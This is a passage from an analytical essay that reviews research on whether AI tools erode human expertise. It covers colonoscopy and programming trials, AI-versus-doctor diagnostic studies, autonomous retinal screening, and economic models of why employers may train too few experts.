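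That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this point to dismiss the worry that skills had drifted for reasons unrelated to AI, but it also makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas after three months of using AI part-time. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a hospital looking for a remedy needs to know the cause, because a doctor who has stopped concentrating may not need retraining.

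Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI. They found polyps in 26.7% of procedures while using it, slightly less often than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it, and report that a few found its sound signal disturbing. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After it was removed, their rate was not clearly lower than at the start, but the interval for them was even wider (0.79–1.34).

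#### Other explanations for the Polish fall

The Polish result may have had little to do with AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried.

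The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. The nearest substitute is the set of procedures the same doctors did with AI, in which they found adenomas 25.3% of the time. That is also lower than the 28.4% they achieved before AI arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. AI normally raises detection, so a low rate even with AI suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that the doctors' unaided performance fell and AI made up for part of the decline.

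If they are right, hospitals may overestimate what AI does for them. A hospital that compared only days with AI and days without it would see an improvement from 22.4% to 25.3%, but would miss that its doctors had done better before it bought the system.

Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

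A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a published comment on the study, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a hypothesis for further research. That seems right, because the finding gives hospitals good reason to monitor unaided performance but does not establish that AI made the doctors worse.

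### A trial with programmers

The best evidence on never-skilling comes from a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python package for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

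According to Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A gap of either size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 programmers ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished both.

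Of the trial's 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. The trial is therefore better evidence about programmers learning an unfamiliar tool than about beginners learning a profession. The group without AI had the higher average at every level of experience, but only four participants had three years' experience or less.

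#### Learning from errors

The median programmer working without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those using AI. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as passing it a function's result when it needed the function itself. Shen and Tamkin think that resolving errors like these taught people the concepts in the quiz. The gap between the groups' scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which fits that explanation.

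This roughly fits the learning claim, since the people who had to deal with their own mistakes learnt more. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned the analysis by question type in advance, and the group without AI also spent more time writing code. That extra practice alone might explain its higher scores. The trial is also no evidence that people need high stakes to learn, because no one suffered from a mistake.

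#### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the AI.

| How they used AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
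| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI repeatedly find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%. What people asked the AI seems to have mattered more than how much they typed, since those who retyped the AI's code scored no better than those who pasted it.

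These groups are too small to rank, and the participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask for explanations may be more curious or more able to begin with, so Anthropic does not claim that the way people used AI caused the difference in their scores. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using it.

Only the four who left everything to the AI saved much time. Employers may therefore have to choose between speed and learning, at least while people are new to a tool.

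#### How far the result extends

The programmers took the quiz straight after an hour's work, so it does not show what they would have remembered a month later. Those who had used AI might have caught up on their next project. The programmers also had less reason to learn Trio than if they had needed it for their jobs. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with AI agents, which write code with less human involvement than a chat assistant.

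The pilot studies also showed how hard it is to measure unaided skill. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next one, after a stricter warning. An employer or examining body that wants to know what people can do alone will probably have to supervise them.

### Evidence from other fields

The design of an AI tutor seems to affect how much people learn from it. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system that teaches through simulated scenarios, and reports a study using bar examination material. Learners who used the system made larger immediate gains than learners with an ordinary AI assistant, by 0.56 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.10–1.05). Its advantage over an AI set up as a teacher was smaller and may have been due to chance. Both comparisons were between AI systems, so they do not show whether the learners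 would have done better without AI.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares how different cohorts of learners practise, to look for effects outside the laboratory. It finds a shift in practice style that is consistent with AI use, but does not establish that AI caused it. Its causal evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's trial, so it is not separate confirmation that AI impairs learning.

Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readings. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. This is good news for patients, but it also supports part of premise 2, that AI takes away work from which people could learn. Because these results describe how well radiologists read with AI, a hospital would have to test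 them without AI to learn whether the lost practice makes them worse at reading alone.

### What practitioners fear

In a 2026 survey of US health workers reported by Lenharo, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Some feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation", while others thought that AI could help to teach it. In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, everyone in one group of interviewees, the "innovation deliverers", raised the risk of deskilling.

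These answers are evidence that people worry about losing expertise, but not that they have lost it. Someone may worry because they have noticed themselves struggling without AI, or because they have read about the Polish study. People also misjudge their own abilities. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done.

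Self-reports may still be a useful early warning. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than those who hadn't, and they had in fact learned less. Some said afterwards that they felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. A hospital whose trainees made similar remarks would have reason to test their skills.

### From narrow skills to judgement

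Spotting a polyp and finding a fault in code are narrow skills, and a researcher can usually establish the right answer for both. Other parts of the same jobs require judgement. A doctor may have to decide whether to remove a growth from a frail patient who bleeds easily, and a programmer may have to decide whether a program is safe enough to release. The colonoscopy studies and the programmer trial did not measure such decisions.

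Judgement may suffer too, because it depends partly on narrow skills. A doctor can't make a good decision about a growth she hasn't noticed, and a programmer who can't find faults doesn't know when to distrust the code. Missed practice in judgement may also be harder to replace, because an instructor can't make up for it later by teaching rules.

AI could also strengthen judgement if it left people more time for difficult decisions. In the Polish and Norwegian clinics, it marked possible polyps but doctors still decided what to do about them, so they got as much practice at those decisions as before. Whether AI weakens judgement probably depends on whether it takes over the decisions themselves or only the work leading up to them.

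Most research on AI and open-ended decisions has not tested how using AI affects people's own expertise. Sánchez's review includes one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors scored 76% with the chatbot GPT-4 and 74% without it. The trial measured how well doctors reasoned while they had AI, not how well they reasoned alone after months of using it.

A more direct test would be to randomly assign trainees to work with or without AI for a year or two. All of them would then work through written cases without AI, including some in which following the usual guideline would harm the patient. Experienced doctors would mark the answers without knowing who had trained with AI. The markers might disagree about the hardest cases, and a trainee who decides well on paper may not do so with a patient waiting.

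Studying real decisions would avoid the second problem but would need far more cases. Suppose one colonoscopy in 50 required a doctor to set a guideline aside. The experienced Norwegian doctors did a little over 1,000 procedures in each phase, so they would have faced only about 20 such decisions before AI and 20 after. Even when comparing all the procedures, the researchers could not rule out a five-point fall in polyp detection.

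## Which human expertise is still needed

Losing a skill does harm only if someone still needs it. If every future colonoscopy includes AI that finds more polyps than any unaided doctor, it may not matter that doctors find fewer without it. Premise 3 of the preservation argument, that society will still need human judgement in high-stakes work, must therefore hold even where AI does the task well.

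An organisation with a capable AI system may still want people for four purposes:

- to take over when the system is unavailable
- to check its output
- to handle cases without precedent and create new knowledge
- to decide what the work is for

Some of these require the old skill in full, while others require only part of it or none.

### The case for letting skills go

Deseret News (2025) published a blunt case against preserving expertise: if people get more done with better results, why should it matter that they forget how to do something they will never have to do again?

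Keeping a skill takes time, and unaided practice can harm patients. In the Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a hospital whose radiologists read 10,000 women's scans without AI to stay in practice would find 14 fewer cancers. It could run the AI afterwards to catch them, but it would then pay for extra reading.

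Surgery offers a precedent for human expertise becoming less necessary. Nabil Chehade had feared that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when they had to, but better techniques meant they had to less often. Requiring every surgeon to perform a quota of open operations would have given some patients larger wounds to preserve a skill that surgeons needed less each year. According to Tanner, Chehade thinks people are clever enough to solve such problems but have to work towards the solutions. Surgeons can treat many complications without opening the abdomen, but not all, so hospitals still need some surgeons who can perform open operations.

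Programmers have let skills go before. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, but most of their successors never learnt to, because newer programming languages do it for them. Some programmers now think they can let go of writing code too. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them, in August 2025. One engineer admitted that his skills were fading but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another said that worrying about getting rusty wrongly assumed that coding would return to what it was before AI.

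### AI against doctors

The case for letting human expertise go is strongest where AI already does the work better than people. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference tools. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

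In this trial, which Sánchez also reviews, the doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjusting for differences between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

The trial took place in late 2023, so it is now dated. Even at the time, it did not show that doctors inevitably worsen AI's performance. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. The cases also included the patient's history, examination findings and test results, so someone had already done the doctor's work of gathering this information.

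Later trials gave doctors a better chance to benefit from AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions with no clear right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, reports that doctors with the chatbot matched the chatbot alone. This is better than falling 16 points behind it, but the doctors still added nothing measurable to its score. *From Tool to Teammate* then introduced a version of GPT-4 designed to work through a diagnosis with the doctor. Cohen writes that, in the Stanford-led trials, AI helped doctors most in structured arrangements like this.

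In April 2026 the journal *Science* published a comparison that used real emergency patients. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), researchers in Boston gave OpenAI's o1-preview and two experienced doctors the records available at three stages, from arrival to admission. Two other doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI, as Fortune (2026) describes. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* gives these results:

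| Task | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on arrival | 67% | 50–55% |
| Diagnosis with more information | 82% | 70–79% |
| Treatment plans | 89% | 34% |

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) explains that the 67% includes answers that were close to correct. Among the 76 patients, the AI's lead over the stronger doctor was about nine patients at arrival and about two once more information was available. A lead of two could easily be chance. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, so the comparison does not show that AI diagnoses better than emergency medicine specialists.

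The AI worked only from text, while a doctor in the room can also see how the patient looks and hear how they breathe. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told KIOS that the AI would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. However, the model was old by the time the study appeared. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, had come out in December 2024.

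Microsoft reported a larger gap in October 2026. Its diagnostic system simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. The system solved 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that it chose tests with a lower estimated cost. But in practice general physicians could refer such patients to a specialist, so the comparison probably understates what the medical profession can do.

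2 Minute Medicine summarises a study in which language models did poorly when a diagnosis was still uncertain, but in the Boston study the AI's lead was largest when the least information was available. The studies used different models and cases, which may explain the conflict.

Experienced doctors may no longer diagnose written cases better than AI can. Preserving their diagnostic skill therefore needs another justification, such as the need for doctors to collect the information for a written case or to make diagnoses if the AI is unavailable.

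### Screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed an AI system called IDx-DR to look for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first such authorisation in any field of medicine.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert graders at a separate reading centre found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 patients with usable results. The AI detected 173 of those 198 and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, it caught 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those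 without it.

Eye specialists may catch fewer cases than the AI system. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which specialists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The trial's listed affiliations include IDx, which makes the system, but the researchers set the targets in advance and discussed them with the FDA.

In practice, the alternative to AI may also be no examination at all, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as doctors recommend. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. If only specialists had been allowed to do the screening, some of these young people would not have been examined.

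Some people still needed to know how to read a retina, although the clinic's staff did not. Expert graders decided which patients counted as having the disease, and eye specialists examine the patients whom the AI refers. The choice of grading standard can greatly change the AI's measured accuracy. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a separate test in which IDx-DR caught 91% of cases under one standard and 68% under another.

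Specialists may also notice problems the system is not designed to detect. In the 2018 trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI did not refer six of them. The AI was not built to find glaucoma, so it had not malfunctioned, but those six patients could have left believing their eyes were healthy.

Autonomous screening therefore lets most clinics do without a skill that the health system as a whole still needs. Once clinicians stop reading the images, developers also stop receiving regular corrections from them.

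### Taking over when the system stops

A doctor who has to take over from AI must still have the full skill, because there is no time to relearn it. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health in North Carolina, has seen how dependent on AI clinicians have become. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said at a *Newsweek* health summit that Tanner covered.

A hospital that rents a model over the internet can lose it when the network fails, the supplier has a fault or the developer withdraws the model. Other hospital equipment already fails with little warning. Heatwaves in May and June 2026 led hospitals in England and Wales to cancel more than 1,100 operations, in some cases because the ventilation and air conditioning in operating theatres had failed, as Eastern Eye reported. Those cancellations did not involve AI, but AI also depends on power and cooling.

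The hospitals responded mostly by making patients wait. A clinic whose retinal AI fails can do the same, so it doesn't need a doctor on standby who can read retinal images. Emergency departments are less able to make patients wait, and at least ten of the cancelled operations were emergency procedures.

Opponents of preservation could argue that a second AI system would be a cheaper reserve than a doctor who keeps their skills up, but this works only if the two systems do not fail together. Two models that run over the internet will both be useless if the hospital loses its connection, even if they come from different developers. A model running on the hospital's own computers, with a separate power supply, would be a better reserve.

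### Checking the output

Anthropic's survey describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise AI, but using AI may erode those skills. One employee worried more about being unable to oversee the AI safely than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proposed a clever but dangerous solution, like something a talented junior might suggest, and that it took experience to see the danger.

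The survey collected opinions from volunteers whose answers were not anonymous. It does not show that anyone had lost the ability to check code. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, but they were using models from 2025, and the share they could delegate may be higher now.

Some checks don't need specialist expertise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference to a paper that may not exist. An expert who reads only the document can't tell whether the paper exists, but anyone can search for it. A company could have thousands of references checked this way without employing a specialist.

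Statistical checks can catch failures that experts miss. Sánchez reviews a hospital model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers compared its predictions with what happened to patients, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The clinicians who used it had not noticed the problem in their routine work. This kind of check requires data on outcomes and someone who understands statistics, but it comes too late for patients already affected by the model's errors. Catching a dangerous recommendation before a nurse carries it out may still require clinical skill.

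Li and colleagues also show why adding a second AI may not help. If a patient's notes wrongly state that she has no allergies, no number of systems reading only those notes can distinguish her from a patient who truly has none, because the notes would be the same in both cases. A doctor could find out by asking the patient, but so could an AI. The check needs information from outside the record, and a person may or may not be the best way to get it.

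The need for checking also depends on how reliable the AI is. If each step of a task has a probability *p* of being correct given that the previous steps were, the chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is *p* to the power *L*. To keep that chance at or above a target *τ*, Li and colleagues place checks no more than ln *τ* / ln *p* steps apart, rounded down. With a target of 50%, a system that gets 95% of steps right needs a check every 13 steps. At 99% it needs one every 68 steps, and at 99.9% every 692. A hospital would want a much stricter target than 50%, but at any target, better AI needs fewer checks. Each checker then gets less practice, unless the hospital divides the remaining checks among fewer people.

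### New cases and new knowledge

Doctors who meet the first patients with a new disease and scientists who get results that contradict accepted theory cannot look up the answer. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that current AI systems are poorly prepared for such work in the natural sciences. Humans still choose which problem to study and what counts as success. The published papers that models train on also leave out most failed experiments and much practical laboratory knowledge, such as which measurements are likely to be artefacts.

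Part of this gap could close if laboratories recorded more of their failures for AI to learn from. Bisht and colleagues mention a machine learning system, trained on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses, that predicted successful conditions better than experienced chemists did.

People also resist evidence that contradicts accepted theory. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that theory ruled out. His colleagues were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the result, but most of the human experts did no better. The case shows the value of having many people work independently, since at least one of them may take an anomaly seriously.

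Bisht and colleagues make an exception for mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. In fields where a test takes months and its result needs interpretation, people still need all the old skill, and perhaps more. Only a small share of practitioners do such work, but if nobody can tell in advance who they will be, a profession may have to train many more people than will end up doing it.

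### Deciding what the work is for

Li and colleagues conclude that people must authorise an AI system's goals and any changes to them, even if machines do all the routine checking. This follows almost by definition, because they consider only AI that serves human purposes. The conclusion is still useful because it separates the authority to set a goal from the skill to achieve it. For example, a patient who has never read a scan can still choose comfort over a few more months of life.

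Many choices require some knowledge of the work. In Cohen's example, a patient has a large mass in the lung, and whether to take a sample immediately or wait depends partly on the patient's wishes and on whether they tend to miss appointments. The patient needs someone to explain what each choice involves, and that person must understand the procedure but may never have performed it. Setting goals therefore seems to require only part of the skill of doing the work, and sometimes none of it.

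Rousse and Scapini think that directing AI is becoming an expertise of its own. They call it "orchestration expertise", the ability to guide, assess and answer for work that people delegate to AI and may not be able to do themselves. They describe three stages. In awakening, a practitioner sees how AI could disrupt the work. In calibration, they learn to fit their judgement to what the machine can do. In reimagination, they redesign the whole way of working. Their main example is an accountant, "Maya", who learns to build AI-assisted systems for analysing business data.

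Rousse and Scapini's account is a philosophical interpretation with illustrative cases, and does not measure how well anyone directs AI. It leaves open how much of the old skill people need to direct AI. Rousse and Scapini fear that AI will remove the junior jobs in which people formed the judgement they now use to direct it. But they also describe an eight-year-old who made a song with AI tools and learnt to tell when the lyrics failed to express what she meant. She learnt something about directing AI without first learning to compose. That may be enough for a song, where she is the judge of what she wants, but not for a company's accounts, where a mistake may look right to anyone who has never prepared them. Rousse and Scapini also ask whether expertise in directing AI will last or is only a stage on the way to fuller automation.

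### When a skill may be let go

Suppose an organisation lets a skill go and later finds that it needs it. Until people have relearnt the skill, its losses will be roughly:

failures per year × share that no other check catches × harm per failure × years to rebuild the skill

If an organisation needs a skill it has lost and takes two years to rebuild it, 20 failures a year at £50,000 each would cost £2 million. If another check catches 90% of the failures, the loss falls to £200,000. If the chance of ever needing the skill again is 10%, the expected losses are £200,000 without the check and £20,000 with it, which the organisation can compare with the cost of keeping people in practice. Nobody can put precise figures on most real cases, but an organisation can still ask how likely it is to need the skill, how long rebuilding would take, how often failures would happen, what each would cost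 and how many another check would catch.

Because the terms multiply, one very small term can make the loss small. An organisation may therefore let a skill lapse if failure would do little harm, if an independent check would catch nearly every failure, or if people could relearn the skill before much harm was done. If none of these is true, it should ensure that enough people keep the skill.

**Mental arithmetic** can safely be lost in most jobs. A shop assistant who can't add up a bill without a till can borrow a calculator, and a mistake does little harm. A nurse who works out drug doses should keep part of the skill, because a misplaced decimal point could kill the patient. She doesn't need to do long division in her head, but she should be able to see that a dose is ten times too large.

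**Celestial navigation** means working out a ship's position from the height of the sun or stars above the horizon, using a clock and a set of tables. It needs no satellite signal, so it provides an independent check that a second satellite receiver cannot, since jamming can disable both receivers. Near the coast, a crew can use radar and landmarks instead, so a harbour ferry can do without the skill, but there are fewer alternatives in mid-ocean. An officer could learn the method ashore, but not from scratch after the signal has disappeared, so an ocean-going ship has reason to carry someone who already knows it, though not everyone on board needs to.

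**Emergency diagnosis** fails all three parts of the test. A mistake can kill within minutes, a second AI that reads the same notes may repeat it, and training a doctor takes years. Hospitals should therefore keep enough doctors who can diagnose without AI to cover every shift, even if AI makes fewer mistakes on average. They may not need to preserve every part of the skill. In one of the Boston cases, the AI suspected from a patient's records that lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. Doctors could rely on AI to suggest such possibilities if they can test for them before acting. It would be harder to give up doctors' ability to examine a patient who can't speak or to notice that someone is about to collapse.

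The expertise that is still needed will change as AI and its backups improve. LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, a reflection by public policy students, recommends that organisations keep revisiting which tasks they delegate. It also warns that people can remain confident in a skill they are losing. The Anthropic engineer who expected his skills to come back may be right, but his employer could only find out by having him work without AI.

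An abandoned skill also becomes harder to recover once the last people who can teach it retire. Theo Zanos, who heads a health AI division at Northwell Health in New York, recalls in Tanner's article that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon displace radiologists. Zanos says the shortage of radiologists is now worse than ever. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists because of that forecast would have made the shortage worse and would need years to recover.

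## Why employers may train too few experts

An employer that will need experts in 2040 can train them itself or hire people others have trained. If too many employers plan to hire, there won't be enough experts. Premise 4 of the preservation argument, that organisations left to themselves will maintain too little expertise, rests largely on this problem.

### Who pays for training, and who benefits

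A hospital that trains a radiologist pays for years of supervision. If she then moves to another hospital, her new employer gains a skilled radiologist without paying for her training. Her patients and the trainees she later teaches also benefit. Economists call such benefits to outsiders externalities. An employer that pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit may decide not to train someone, even when the total benefit far exceeds the cost.

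Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* uses two banks to illustrate a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. Goldman Sachs has little reason to spend millions on training analysts if JPMorgan can hire them afterwards. The problem arises only with general skills, which workers can use elsewhere. A hospital that teaches staff to use its own records system need not worry that a rival will pay more for that knowledge.

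The risk of losing trained staff does not by itself make employers train too few, because trainees can cover the cost of training by accepting low pay while they learn. They have a reason to do so, since they will earn more for the rest of their careers. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can also bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts. Work like this lets employers recover the cost of training before the trainee can leave.

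Beginners can pay for their training by accepting lower wages only if their work is worth more than they need to live on. Suppose it costs £60,000 to train someone whose work is worth £40,000 a year while she learns. If she can live on £30,000, she can repay the cost in six years by accepting that wage. If AI cuts the value of her work to £32,000, she can contribute only £2,000 a year and would need 30 years. She may also be unable to borrow the money, since a bank can't repossess a skill if she fails to repay.

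### When a beginner is worth training

Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask in *Training in the Age of AI* when this bargain survives. They assume that the apprentice has no money to pay for training and that nobody can hold her to a promise to pay later. The employer therefore trains her in exchange for work, and prolongs the training to get more work from her.

AI affects the bargain in two ways. It does the simplest tasks at almost no cost, so a beginner has to know more before her work is worth anything. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo says "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the apprentice more to learn and makes her more valuable in the later years of training.

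Garicano and Rayo combine the two effects in the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter and may become unprofitable.

A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the trainee earns only her living costs and can leave at any time to earn whatever her current knowledge lets her produce. To keep her, the employer has to teach gradually, so that finishing is always worth at least as much to her as leaving. Her output therefore has to grow throughout training at *r*, the annual rate at which both sides discount future income. Longer training gives the employer more years of her work, but she must start at a lower output. The employer gains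 most by training her for 1/*r* years, or ten years at a discount rate of 10%, and starting her at 1/*e*, or about 37%, of a graduate's output.

AI does not disturb this plan if it produces less than a beginner at that starting level. If it produces more, the employer has to bring her up to a higher level before her work has any value, and then has less left to teach in exchange for it. With a graduate's output held constant, the calculation gives these results:

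| Graduate's output relative to AI alone | Length of training | Employer's gain, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 1.25 | 2.2 years | 49% |
| 1.1 | 1 year | 24% |

The employer's gain from training falls slowly at first and then steeply. The figures exclude the costs of recruitment and supervision, so in practice an employer would stop training before its gain reached zero. But if AI doubled a graduate's output, the employer's gain at a ratio of 1.25 would still be 97% of what it was before AI. A ratio above *e* is therefore enough to keep training profitable, but training can also be profitable at a lower ratio.

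Kellogg Insight applies the model to a law firm. Junior lawyers who no longer do menial work start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they also finish training sooner, so the partners get less from them in total. To find its own ratio, a firm would have to measure what its best-trained people produce with AI and what AI produces alone. That may be feasible for contract review but is much harder for advice that keeps a client out of court.

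### Learning from weaker mentors

Ide (2026) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that automation could damage expertise even if every beginner still found a job. His model concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill people cannot fully write down and so pass on by working together.

People in the model work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices start out identical and have no savings. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each active expert employs more than one novice. Skills rise over time because the best experts train several successors and the least skilled find nobody to work for them.

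When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The novices whom the best experts no longer hire work for less skilled experts instead. Output rises at once, because the machines do the tasks better and more experts have novices to work with. But fewer of the next generation learn from the best experts, so that generation has less skill to pass on.

Ide illustrates this with a case in which automation reduces the number of novices each expert needs from 1.7 to 1.2. By his formula, output immediately rises by about 68%, but growth per period slows from about 30% to 10%. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation, and the gap then widens. The discount factor he uses suggests periods of about ten years, so the reversal would take roughly 30 years. He chose the values to show how the model works, not to predict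 what AI will do. Whether the eventual loss outweighs the early gain depends on how much weight one gives to later generations.

The best experts cut too many posts because novices cannot pay the full value they would get from them. A novice can accept lower pay in return for training, but can offer nothing more once pay reaches zero. Ide thinks this helps explain why so many people compete for places at leading firms. The consultancy McKinsey, for example, accepts 0.6% of applicants. If applicants could pay for their training, such firms would have a reason to keep posts they now automate.

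Automation does not always cause this loss. If AI saves experts enough time, each can take on more projects and may employ more novices than before. This can happen only if the machines are much better than novices and the remaining human tasks don't take up most of the expert's attention. Technology that creates new work for novices speeds up learning, and automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Experts with fewer novices may also teach each one better, a possibility Ide considers in an extension.

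Assuming that a novice simply copies her mentor's skill is a drastic simplification, but where people start does seem to matter. Ide cites a 2006 study in which Paul Oyer found that economists who entered a weak academic job market got posts at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive in research for years afterwards. Oyer did not study AI, and nobody has yet shown that AI moves beginners to weaker mentors.

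### Shared knowledge

People can also learn too little when no employer is involved. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models individuals who decide how much effort to put into learning. Good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Effort spent on one's own case also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, a programmer may track down a rare fault mainly to repair her own system, but a clear public account of it would help many others. She gains little from helping them, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

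AI in this model advises people on their particular cases, so they have less reason to learn for themselves. Their decisions may improve at first. But they add less to shared knowledge, which also goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear. As it shrinks, knowledge of particular cases becomes less useful, and people make even less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the process with this equation:

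1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λIe*) + *Σ*²

Here *X* is the precision of shared knowledge now, and *X*′ is its precision in the next period. Each person's effort is *e* (not the constant above), *I* measures how many people pool what they learn, *λ* is how much their effort adds, and *Σ*² is how fast the world changes. AI does not appear in the equation because it harms shared knowledge indirectly, by reducing *e*.

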